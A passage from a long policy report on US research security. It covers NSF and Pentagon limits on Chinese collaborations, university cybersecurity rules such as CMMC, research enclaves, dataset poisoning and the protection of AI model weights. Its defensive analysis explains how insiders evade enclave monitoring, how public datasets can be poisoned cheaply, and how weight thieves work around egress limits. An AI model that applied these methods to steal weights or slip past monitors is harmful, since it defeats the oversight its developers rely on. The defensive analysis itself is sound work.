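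The ban covers 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. It is less clear how much of Chinese science those lists cover. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* relays a report that the ban extends to nearly all Chinese research institutions, while RPI's *General Research Security Requirements* stresses that the ban depends on whether an institution is listed, not on its country. China has over a thousand degree-granting universities, so a list of 130 names, or even several hundred, can't include most of them. But the listed ones include many of the country's best, the ones American scientists most want to work with.

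### The Pentagon audits 30 universities

On August 17 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their partnerships with foreign institutions, most of them Chinese. The universities had two weeks to end any problematic arrangements or risk losing funding (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). The department did not publish their names, but an official told Hollingsworth anonymously that they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins.

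Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without any evidence. She said the council had helped the government develop the Section 1286 list, and most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She also worried that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for partnerships older than the list. The timing partly supports her concern, because the Pentagon had added the newest names less than four weeks before it issued the order. A partnership with Fudan could have gone from acceptable in early July to threatening a university's funding by the end of August.

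The department announced the results on October 19. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that every university dealt with its ties to institutions on the list, and that the audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". The Pentagon praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin.

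John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) that the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern". The Pentagon's wording is looser. Its total includes precautionary terminations with institutions that are not on the Section 1286 list, and a "termination-related action" could mean closing a joint laboratory or cancelling a long-unused student exchange. The average is about three actions per university. The audits therefore show that universities still had ties to cut, but they provide no evidence that any research had leaked.

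The money also seems small. The University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2026) reports that major American universities received at least $27.6 million from foreign entities on government watch lists in the second half of 2025. The federal government gives universities roughly $60 billion a year for research, which is about a thousand times as much over the same period.

### The fight over NSF's grant terms

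NSF planned to start its ban together with new grant rules, called the Guidance on Financial Assistance. The first draft of the rules, in June, drew more than 3,000 comments. The University of California urged NSF not to finalize it, citing its effects on international collaboration among many other things.

NSF published a milder version on October 28. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological and medical research societies, thanked the agency for tying the ban to specific government lists and for adopting definitions from existing laws. NSF also kept a protection for scientists who take part in international conferences and exchanges that involve open, reciprocal sharing of information, and dropped the proposed ban on spending grant money on publication costs.

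McKenzie reported on December 4 that universities and scientific societies were still dissatisfied, warning that the revised restrictions could make compliance harder and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

*New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, advice from the law firm Steptoe on the July letter, explains why universities are nervous. NSF had not defined "collaboration", so joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data might all count. The reference to contracts might even cover buying standard laboratory tools from a listed company. It was also unclear whether the ban would apply to grants already under way.

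A false certification can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses and rewards whistleblowers. The act covers reckless statements as well as deliberate lies. Steptoe recommends that universities set up a central office to review grant applications rather than let professors prepare them alone. Law firms earn money from compliance work, so they have a reason to emphasize the danger. But a university that guesses wrong about a $1 million grant could owe $3 million, and it can avoid that risk by telling the professor to drop the Chinese partner.

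AI researchers have to guess what counts as collaboration. A doctoral student who downloads an open-weight model from Baidu is almost certainly not collaborating with the company, because nobody there is taking part in her research. Emailing Baidu's engineers about a bug probably isn't collaboration either, but it probably becomes collaboration if they help her fix the bug and she makes them co-authors.

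### What Congress has passed

NSF can reverse its ban as easily as it announced it, so supporters want Congress to write one into law. Their first attempt was the SAFE Research Act, included in the House version of the defence bill for 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have barred agencies from funding a scientist who was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose research collaborators were. Zhang (2025) reported that a scientist who ended such a tie would have had to wait five years for federal money, unless the tie ended within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

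Universities complained of the bill's "enormously broad definitions". The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) says collaboration would have included study-abroad programmes and conference participation. It also describes the penalties as retroactive, although the 90-day window would have let many researchers avoid them. The American Physical Society and AAU opposed the bill, and negotiators left it out of the final law, according to AIP. The negotiators also dropped a Senate provision that would have barred universities with Pentagon research money from any contract with certain countries or foreign entities of concern.

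Moolenaar's next bill, the SIRA Act, would restrict what scientists do with a grant instead of disqualifying them from getting one, as the SAFE Act would have done. The U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), introduced in May, would forbid anyone to use federal research awards to collaborate with a listed entity or "an individual associated with such an entity". A professor could keep a separate Chinese project and still get a grant.

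The Senate bill defines collaboration within the award broadly enough to include co-authorship, access to datasets or software, visiting scholars and joint supervision of students. An agency head could waive the ban if national security required it, or if the partnership was essential to a clear purpose that scientists could not reasonably achieve without it. The agency would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

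The bill does not define "associated", so it is unclear whether a recent graduate of Fudan would count. The bill also covers any other restrictive list that the president or certain cabinet members make for reasons of national security, foreign policy or human rights. An administration could therefore widen the ban without returning to Congress.

Congress had not passed SIRA by October 19, when Moolenaar again called for it. The provisions that have advanced concern only the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would make the department's research security programme permanent, according to AAU. The bill would also require universities that receive over $50 million a year in federal research funding to appoint a chief research security officer. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense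 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps a section on making the programme permanent. Another section extends the existing limit on funding fundamental research with certain academic institutions.

### What a joint paper shows

The House Select Committee on China's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) bases its case for bans on the committee's own investigations, federal enforcement actions and inspector general findings. Counts of joint papers are central to the committee's investigations. Besides the roughly 1,400 papers with Pentagon support, the committee has counted more than 4,300 with Energy Department support over the same two years. About half of the Energy Department papers involved institutions linked to China's military or defence industry.

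To produce a count like this, investigators search a database for papers that acknowledge the agency's funding and list a Chinese address for at least one author. They then compare the addresses with a list of institutions that have military ties. Anyone with access to the database can repeat the count. It shows that American funding and a Chinese address appeared on the same paper, but not that the funding paid for useful knowledge to reach the Chinese military.

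A paper can enter the count even if nobody at the Chinese institution worked on it. For example, a Chinese postdoctoral researcher might spend three years in Illinois on a Pentagon grant, finish the work and take a job in Shanghai. If the paper appears a year later with both addresses, it is counted. Another paper might have nine authors and acknowledge six grants, with the American grant paying only for the American part. Some papers from 2023 describe partnerships that had already ended, because papers take time to appear. The count can also miss collaborations, since a professor who secretly runs a laboratory in Wuhan has good reason to leave its address off.

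Real collaboration transfers practical know-how, but counting papers can't measure that transfer or show which partner learned more. Investigators would have to sample papers and establish who did what, what the Chinese group could do afterwards that it couldn't before, and whether any of that was used in military work. The committee's nitrogen research example comes closest to this, but it is a single case that the committee chose.

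For most AI papers, the advantage gained from collaboration probably fades sooner than in fields that depend on rare equipment. Many researchers release their code within weeks of the paper, and a capable outsider can then catch up quickly. But a partner who has spent a year on the project still knows more, especially about training large models, where much of the skill is practical.

### The cost to American science

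Joint work between the US and China was shrinking well before the 2026 bans. *NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (roughly, "NSF's ban on Chinese entities seriously damages US-China scientific cooperation"; Hu, 2026) cites a Quincy Institute finding that the number of joint papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024. Neither source is neutral, since Hu writes for Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, and Quincy is a Washington think tank that favours less confrontation with China. Possible causes of the fall include the China Initiative, visa restrictions, the pandemic and China's own limits on sharing data.

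Hu adds that China kept rising in international rankings of research quality while the joint papers declined. This counts somewhat against the idea that a ban would hold China back, though nobody knows how fast China would have risen with more American partners.

American scientists benefit from these partnerships in ways that are hard to total. In the 1990s, for example, American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 women in China and showed that a daily folic acid pill greatly reduced serious birth defects of the brain and spine. Researchers could not easily have run a study of that size in the United States, and its results helped pregnant women in other countries too.

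Joint AI research gives Americans the same kind of access to Chinese work that Congress worries about giving China to American work. Professors in both countries can read each other's published papers without collaborating, but an American professor with a Chinese partner also sees unpublished work and data, and meets students she may want to recruit. American researchers lost little by giving this up when their laboratories were far ahead. China now publishes more AI papers than any other country, so they lose more from the same ban than they would have in 2010.

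### Whether the lists fit the ban

Hu's main objection is that NSF is using the lists for something they weren't meant to do. The Entity List controls exports, and the export rules exempt published fundamental research. The Section 1260H list keeps companies out of the American military's supply chain, and the Covered List keeps certain products off the American market. In Hu's view, none of them gives the government a reason to stop two scientists from writing a paper together. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) presented the criticism to English-speaking readers. China's commerce ministry has separately called the additions to the Section 1286 list "baseless smearing", according to The Standard's *China says it will defend its research institutions after US sanctions list*.

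Hu is right about what those three lists restrict. UCSF, an American university, likewise tells its researchers that Congress and the agencies created the lists under different laws and for different purposes. But UCSF adds that research funders may use the lists to set further conditions on their funding. Hu also leaves out the Section 1286 list, which the Pentagon compiles specifically to protect research.

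Supporters reply that the original purpose doesn't matter much. If the government thinks a company is too dangerous to sell chips to or buy phones from, they see no reason for taxpayers to fund research with it. "Americans' tax dollars should never subsidize China's military ambitions," Moolenaar said after the audits. He wants all agencies to apply a single standard, so that a scientist the Pentagon turns down can't take the same partnership to another funder. He has also asked the Pentagon to add institutions and talent programmes to the Section 1286 list.

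The argument about subsidies is strong when the partner is a laboratory that designs weapons, but much weaker when the partner is a telecommunications company listed because of its routers and the research is about bird calls. NSF could have started with the Section 1286 list and the Entity List entries that concern military research, then added others when it had a reason. That would have meant more work for NSF and slightly more complicated rules for universities, but the ban would have matched the risk more closely.

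Hu also predicts a chilling effect, in which American scientists avoid even unlisted Chinese partners. The audits suggest this is already happening. Universities ended some ties with unlisted institutions as a precaution, and the Pentagon congratulated them for going further than it required.

### Canada's second list

Canada considers the subject of the research as well as the institution. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied to federal research grants since May 2024. The funding agencies refuse a grant only if the project aims to advance a sensitive technology and any researcher on it is currently affiliated with, or receives money or other support from, an institution of concern. The government has published a list of 11 broad technology areas and another of about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

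A Canadian anthropologist with a post at a listed Chinese university can therefore still get a grant to study village festivals, whereas NSF's ban would exclude an American anthropologist in the same position. Canada also distinguishes between developing a technology and using it. A marine biologist who counts seals with existing image-recognition software is not advancing AI, so the restriction doesn't apply even if her research partner works for a listed institution.

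Applicants have to judge for themselves whether their project advances a sensitive technology, and they have an incentive to say that it only uses one. Officials have to keep the list of fields up to date, and JASON's objection to lists of sensitive fields applies here too.

The second list makes little difference to AI researchers. AI is one of the 11 areas, and almost anyone working to improve a machine-learning method is trying to advance AI. A Canadian machine-learning professor with a post at a listed university would get the same refusal as an American one.

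## Securing the computers and data used for funded research

Banning listed partners does not stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. Funders rely on universities to secure their own computers, and they require stronger protection for more sensitive data. Government-wide rules require the holder of an ordinary grant to take "reasonable" cybersecurity measures, while a laboratory that holds controlled Army photographs under a Pentagon contract must meet 110 requirements.

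### Why universities are hard to defend

A university has less control over its computers than a bank does, because a bank can decide which computers its staff use and block everything else. Many of a university's hundreds of research groups buy their own servers with grant money and leave a doctoral student to run them. When the student graduates, the server often keeps running without anyone installing updates, and the central IT office may not know it exists.

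Visiting scholars, summer students and co-authors elsewhere all need accounts, and professors often leave a former colleague's account open because they are still finishing a paper together. Few AI groups can afford enough specialised chips of their own, so they share clusters, which are large sets of linked computers. An attacker who steals one password for a cluster can log in to the same system that holds everyone else's files.

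Universities also have to share data, because funders want it released and scientists send each other huge files. A security officer who sees two terabytes leaving for Germany therefore can't tell from the size alone whether it is theft or a routine exchange with a co-author.

### What ordinary grants require

Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also certify that they run a research security programme that includes cybersecurity. The White House's 2022 guidance listed fourteen basic protections, such as checking users' identities, fixing known flaws promptly and protecting scientific data from ransomware (software that locks up files until the victim pays). In July 2024 the White House replaced the list with a promise by universities to follow NIST's guidance for research institutions within a year of its publication.

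NIST issued a draft, *Cybersecurity for Research*, in August 2023. It mostly describes the problem and collects existing advice, so a university can't use it as a checklist. According to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), universities were still waiting in February 2026, five years after NSPM-33, for the final cybersecurity guidelines and for agencies to start requiring the certification. The White House was still promising guidelines in its August strategy.

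Secrecy is less of a concern for open research projects, since most of their files will be public within a year or two. But they can still lose data to ransomware or publish a wrong result because someone tampered with the files. Backups and prompt updates would probably help these projects more than strict limits on who can read their drafts.

Smaller institutions, below the $50 million threshold, can ask for help from the SECURE Center, which shares information about research security risks and offers training. NSF is spending $67 million on the center over five years. The center can advise a small college about risks, but the college still has to find someone to update its servers.

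### Controlled information and the Pentagon's scheme

The rules become much more specific when a university holds controlled unclassified information for the government. The standard is NIST Special Publication 800-171, whose second revision has 110 requirements in 14 groups. These include a second proof of identity at login, encryption, activity logs, locked rooms and a plan for responding to cyber attacks. NIST issued a third revision in 2024, but the Pentagon still uses the second. NIH has also adopted the standard for scientists who use its restricted human genetic data.

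The Pentagon has had trouble getting contractors to comply with its cybersecurity requirements. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies did not apply them consistently. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes proof of compliance a condition of winning a contract. CMMC mostly checks whether contractors follow rules they had already accepted.

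| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned check | Check in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor assesses itself every year | Same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years for most contracts, self-assessment for the rest | Self-assessment every three years, confirmed annually, with some government checks |
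| 3 | Controlled information on the most critical programmes | The same 110 plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors every three years | Not in use |

Phase 1, which relies on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. EDUCAUSE, an association for university IT staff, warned in *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025) that universities without a completed assessment could not compete for some Pentagon research contracts from that date. Phase 2 would have brought in the outside assessors a year later, but the Department of War suspended it on July 13, 2026 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole scheme. The task force has since outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the scheme remains paused in Phase 1.

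Contractors must meet all 15 requirements to pass Level 1. They can pass Level 2 conditionally with a few requirements unmet, but must meet those within 180 days.

Fundamental research is mostly exempt from the Pentagon's CMMC rule because its results are meant for publication. EDUCAUSE's *CMMC Program Rule Finalized* (2024) called this "a significant victory" for universities. However, COGR's *CMMC Overview Update* (2025) notes that, according to the Pentagon's explanation of the rule, the safeguards still apply to fundamental research if the department decides it meets the definition of controlled information.

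CU Boulder's *CMMC Requirements* says that a contract requiring Level 2 or 3 may mean the project does not count as fundamental research. The university should then check whether the project will also lose its export exemption.

### Who should check, and who pays

A case against Georgia Tech illustrates the risk of self-assessment. The Justice Department alleged that one of the university's laboratories, which did cybersecurity research for the Air Force and DARPA, had no antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. The department also alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 out of 110 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Georgia Tech had argued that the government had said the research needed no such restrictions. Its research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 to settle the case, without admitting liability.

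The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits CMMC's assessors, told the Pentagon that self-assessment has already failed and that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". The Cyber AB would lose much of its purpose without outside assessments, but a visiting assessor would probably have quickly questioned Georgia Tech's alleged score.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, blames cost for the suspension of phase 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, she says that the current and planned requirements impose "prohibitive compliance costs", especially on small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses. In its 2024 rule,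 the Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small organization about $105,000. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, on the grounds that contractors already had to meet them. The two figures are therefore hard to compare, and a company that had ignored the old rules would pay far more under the new scheme than one that had followed them.

There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that around 100 were available and that experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands. In the 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that about 77,000 organizations would eventually need an outside assessment. To assess them all in three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete more than 250 assessments a year, or about one every working day. GAO found in March that the Pentagon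 had not planned for a shortage of assessors. The department accepted GAO's recommendation, and four months later it suspended the phase that would have required the assessors.

According to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments on reform, and over half favoured the pause. This isn't surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies also argued that a certificate describes security on a single day, while security needs constant attention. She is right, but a self-assessment has the same limitation and is easier to get wrong. Her argument supports adding continuous checks to outside ones better than it supports having neither.

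EDUCAUSE (2026), which represents universities, told the task force that the scheme suits traditional defence contractors better than academic laboratories, that people interpret many of the 110 requirements in widely different ways, and that the paperwork diverts money from security. It asked for Pentagon specialists who could explain what the department expects.

The University of Nebraska's preparations show how much work is involved. The university began in January 2024 and has finished its self-assessments, but in September 2026 it was still running practice assessments and looking for an outside assessor (Washburn, 2026). Researchers whose projects need Level 2 will have to move into a new secure computing environment. A small college with a single Pentagon contract would have to do much of the same work, and could easily decide the contract wasn't worth it.

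The usual argument for holding every institution to the same security standard is that a stolen file does the same damage whether it came from a small college or a large contractor, and that attackers look for the weakest holder. This is a good reason to keep a single standard. A small college could meet it by renting space in a secure system run by a larger university or a commercial provider instead of building its own. The Pentagon could also mark fewer files as controlled. Harper reports that contractors complained about its inconsistent marking, and a file marked by mistake can subject its holder to all 110 requirements.

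### Inside a research enclave

Nebraska is building a secure environment called an enclave, a set of computers and storage kept apart from the rest of the campus network. A university training a model to find damaged bridges might use both public photographs and controlled ones from the Army. It would put the Army's photographs in an enclave and let its students work on them there.

To log in, a student gives a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key. The system then checks that she belongs to the project. An attacker can't log in with a stolen password alone, which would defeat most attacks like the Mabna emails. But some attackers use a fake login page to capture the code as well and use it immediately. Hardware keys prevent this because they respond only to the genuine site. Login checks can't prevent theft by a student who is authorized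 to use the system.

Once inside, she sees the photographs on a remote desktop and can't copy them to her laptop. The storage is encrypted and has no direct connection to the internet or the campus network, so an intruder who takes over a neglected server in the physics department can't reach it. This isolation frustrates AI researchers, who constantly download free software written by strangers. The enclave's staff usually keep a store of approved packages, which helps, but a malicious package that gets into the store will run alongside the photographs. Many enclaves also have too few AI chips to train a large model, which strongly tempts the students to move the data to faster computers elsewhere.

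The system records each login, each file opened and each large transfer, and sends the records to a separate computer where an intruder can't easily erase them. Software flags odd behaviour, such as an account opening 50,000 photographs at three in the morning, but a student training a model does the same thing. A patient insider in an enclave could also keep within normal limits. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied files for most of a year. But the records let investigators later determine what a thief took, if someone kept them long enough.

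When the student wants to take a result out of the enclave, she puts it in a holding area and a reviewer decides whether to release it. The reviewer can easily check a table of accuracy scores, and can read a few hundred lines of code. Model weights are much harder to check, because a file of several billion numbers looks the same whether or not the model has memorized some of the Army's photographs. The reviewer could test the model by trying to make it reproduce them, but failing to extract a photograph doesn't prove that nobody else could. NIH tells scientists not to share generative models trained on its restricted genetic data, and the university could likewise keep the weights in the enclave. Reviewing results also doesn't stop a student from photographing her screen.

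If ransomware gets in, staff disconnect the affected machines, find out how the attacker entered, rebuild the systems and restore the data from backups. A Pentagon contractor must also report the incident to the department within 72 hours. Recovery depends on having a backup that the attacker couldn't reach and having practised restoring it. Backups don't help once data has been stolen, and they can fail without any attacker. In December 2021, a faulty update to a backup program at Kyoto University deleted about 77 terabytes of research files from its supercomputer, and some groups never got their data back.

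### Supercomputers

Supercomputers are difficult to fit into an enclave because they exist to let many people run their own programs on shared machines. An unknown program, which would be a warning sign on an office network, is probably legitimate research there. Security software also slows the work. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that have to stay synchronized, so if a virus scan delays one chip, the others wait.

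NIST's 2024 guidance on high-performance computing, Special Publication 800-223, divides each system into four zones. Users log in through an access zone, which is exposed to the internet and needs the closest monitoring. Their programs run in a computing zone, and their files are kept in a storage zone. Administrators use a management zone that ordinary users can't enter. This division lets operators put slow security checks in the access zone and leave the computing zone fairly free to run at full speed. In 2025 NIST drafted a companion document that adapts 60 of the government's standard security controls to these systems.

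The division limits what an attacker can do with a stolen user account, but the storage zone remains a weak point. Thousands of processors must read from it quickly, so many projects share one file system, and one permissions mistake can expose another project's data. Scientists also have accounts on several machines and move between them. In May 2020 attackers used stolen university logins to get into supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, apparently to generate cryptocurrency rather than to steal research. ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer at the time, was closed to users for over a week.

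### Altered data

An intruder who changes research data may do more harm than one who copies it, because the scientists keep using the data without knowing it is wrong. Suppose someone gets into the bridge project's files and changes the labels on 200 photographs of one type of crack from "damaged" to "sound", in both the training and test data. The model learns to label that type of crack as sound, and its mistakes count as correct answers in testing, so the published accuracy barely changes. Anyone who later downloads the dataset also gets the false labels.

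Attackers can tamper with some public datasets without breaking into a computer. Many large image collections contain only a list of web addresses, and each research group downloads the pictures itself. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired web domains and put different pictures at the old addresses. They calculated that controlling 0.01% of either of two well-known collections would have cost $60. Earlier experiments had found that this share could be enough to plant some kinds of fault in a model.

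The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. If anyone alters even one pixel, the hash changes. The bridge team can record the hashes when the photographs arrive, store them somewhere else and check them before each training run. This costs almost nothing. Matching hashes prove only that the files haven't changed since the team recorded the hashes, so the check wouldn't detect photographs that were wrong when they arrived or labels that a team member had already falsified. To catch those, the team could have a second person relabel a random sample and keep a small test set that nobody working on the model can edit.

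SP 800-171 gives limited help against data tampering because NIST wrote it to keep controlled information confidential. Some of its requirements, such as login checks and activity records, also make tampering harder, but a university could meet all 110 and still be unable to tell whether someone had changed the labels in its data. For open research, where confidentiality matters least, hashes and independent test sets are arguably the best value of any measure in this field.

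### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission combines most of these problems. In the founding order, the president told the department to build the shared platform from its laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services. The department's supercomputers include Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, which are among the world's fastest, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). El Capitan mainly runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons.

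The platform is also meant to offer open scientific data, government collections, companies' private data and data produced by simulations. Scientists would use these to train models for particular fields. AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) would test ideas and automate research, in some cases by directing robotic laboratories.

Many of the users will come from outside the government. The order calls for partnerships with universities and companies, and in December 2025 the department signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA. The memoranda do not by themselves give anyone access to data. Outside scientists already use Frontier and Aurora, and those working abroad can also compete for time on them.

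The order has four main requirements on security:

- the platform must meet the government's rules on classification, cybersecurity and the safety of its supply chain;
- the plan for adding data from universities, companies and other agencies must include cybersecurity measures that match the risk;
- outside partners must follow uniform and strict rules on access to data, models and computers, including export controls and privacy law;
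- the department must vet and authorize users to the highest standards.

The order leaves the Energy Secretary to decide what the highest standards are. It doesn't specify, for example, whether a Chinese doctoral student at an American university could use the platform, or whether a company's engineers would need the same checks as laboratory staff. It gives the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version, but sets no deadline for the vetting procedures, so they are more likely to be delayed.

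The laboratories' existing vetting of foreign nationals fills some of the gap. Since April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver to enter the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, which include Livermore but not Argonne or Oak Ridge. The doctoral student might get an account on Argonne's Aurora but be refused entry to Livermore's non-public areas. A shared platform needs a single access rule for data that both laboratories have contributed, and the stricter rule would exclude people who can use some of that data today.

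The House Science Committee notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended secure access to restricted scientific data through NSF and the Energy Department. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security data centres that could protect sensitive government AI work from attacks by foreign states. These standards would suit Genesis well, although the plan assigned them to NIST, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, without mentioning the Energy Department.

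Combining the data creates a risk that checking individual users won't remove. Under the classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can become classified if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. One laboratory's measurements of heat-resistant alloys and another's simulations of shock waves may each be harmless, but a model trained on both might reveal information about warheads that neither laboratory would have disclosed. This could happen even if every user had permission to see every file used to train the model. The department would have to test the trained model as well as the data, and decide separately who may use the model and who may read the files.

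Tampering could also spread further than in a university project. If someone alters a shared dataset, several laboratories may train models on it before anyone notices, and a robotic laboratory may run the wrong experiments overnight. The department can limit the damage by recording hashes for each dataset, noting which models used it, and having a scientist repeat a sample of the robots' experiments by hand.

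## Keeping trained models from being stolen or copied

A laboratory can use a hash to detect that someone has altered its model, but not that someone has copied it. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model and can run it without the developer's filters or usage limits. A competitor can get some of the same abilities without breaking in, by opening ordinary accounts, asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Guarding the weights does not prevent this, because the developer sends out the answers itself.

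### RAND's five levels

Developers usually describe the security of their models' weights on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues devised in 2024 for RAND, a research institute with many government clients. They defined each level by the attacker it should stop. They also found 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was one of the researchers.

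| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
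| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To reach level 3, a developer must keep its own engineers from leaving with the weights on a drive, as well as keep out foreign criminals.

Training methods and design know-how are harder to guard than model weights, which are a single large file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen.

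The most detailed plan for level 5 is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written by members of a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. Under the draft, a developer would train and run its best models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in smaller enclaves inside that network, each in a single building, where chips would run only approved code and hardware would limit how much data could leave.

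The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It started with buildings and chips because these take years to change. Thiergart and colleagues admit that some large problems remain. Companies now spread training runs over several sites, but the draft would require them to carry any large data transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make such training impossible. The task force also doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to catch someone recruited by a foreign state. The standard is voluntary and still at version 0.1. In an essay for the think tank IFP, members of the RAND team have proposed a national effort to reach level 5.

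### Where developers stand

The leading companies are at roughly level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about its own security. In May 2025 it described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, and said they were meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. That month it also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

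Anthropic's position had changed little by the following summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of a 186-page company document, reports that states using previously unknown software flaws were still out of scope. Anthropic said no leading developer could stop them. Companies have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness, so this admission is fairly good evidence. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended protection between about level 2 and level 4, depending on the model's capabilities, but did not promise any of it.

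Competition is one reason for the slow progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's revised safety policy, explains that the company now makes some protections, including one of the higher RAND levels, conditional on its rivals adopting them too. The analysis argues that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones.

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done little on the accompanying physical security. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams by early 2027. If that happens, the models will become far more valuable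 to a foreign state before the defences are ready.

### How long copying takes

Anthropic's most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large, a limit that ordinary users hardly notice can greatly slow a thief.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 10 million bits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary text could leave at the same rate, assuming 2,500 characters to a page.

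| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Pages of text per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 500,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 50,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 500 |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 50 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 5 |

At most of these speeds, the limit only delays a theft. If the software raises an alarm on the first day but nobody reads it until the tenth, the thief will already have the model. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use one of its unreleased models for about two weeks. They never reached the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering it. But a thief with two weeks of access to the weights over a 10-megabit-per-second connection could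 copy 1.5 terabytes.

The thief can also shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely, which can halve the size of the file for a small loss in quality. The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the whole site, because if ten machines each have their own limit, the thief can use all ten. The limit has no effect on copies kept elsewhere. A talk titled *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, mentioned that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

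A very low limit on outgoing data could work even if nobody noticed the theft, which is what Thiergart and colleagues want for level 5. The theft would take two and a half years, and by then the stolen model would be badly out of date. However, a company could hardly serve millions of customers at five pages a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the enclave, which then writes the full text.

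### How distillation works

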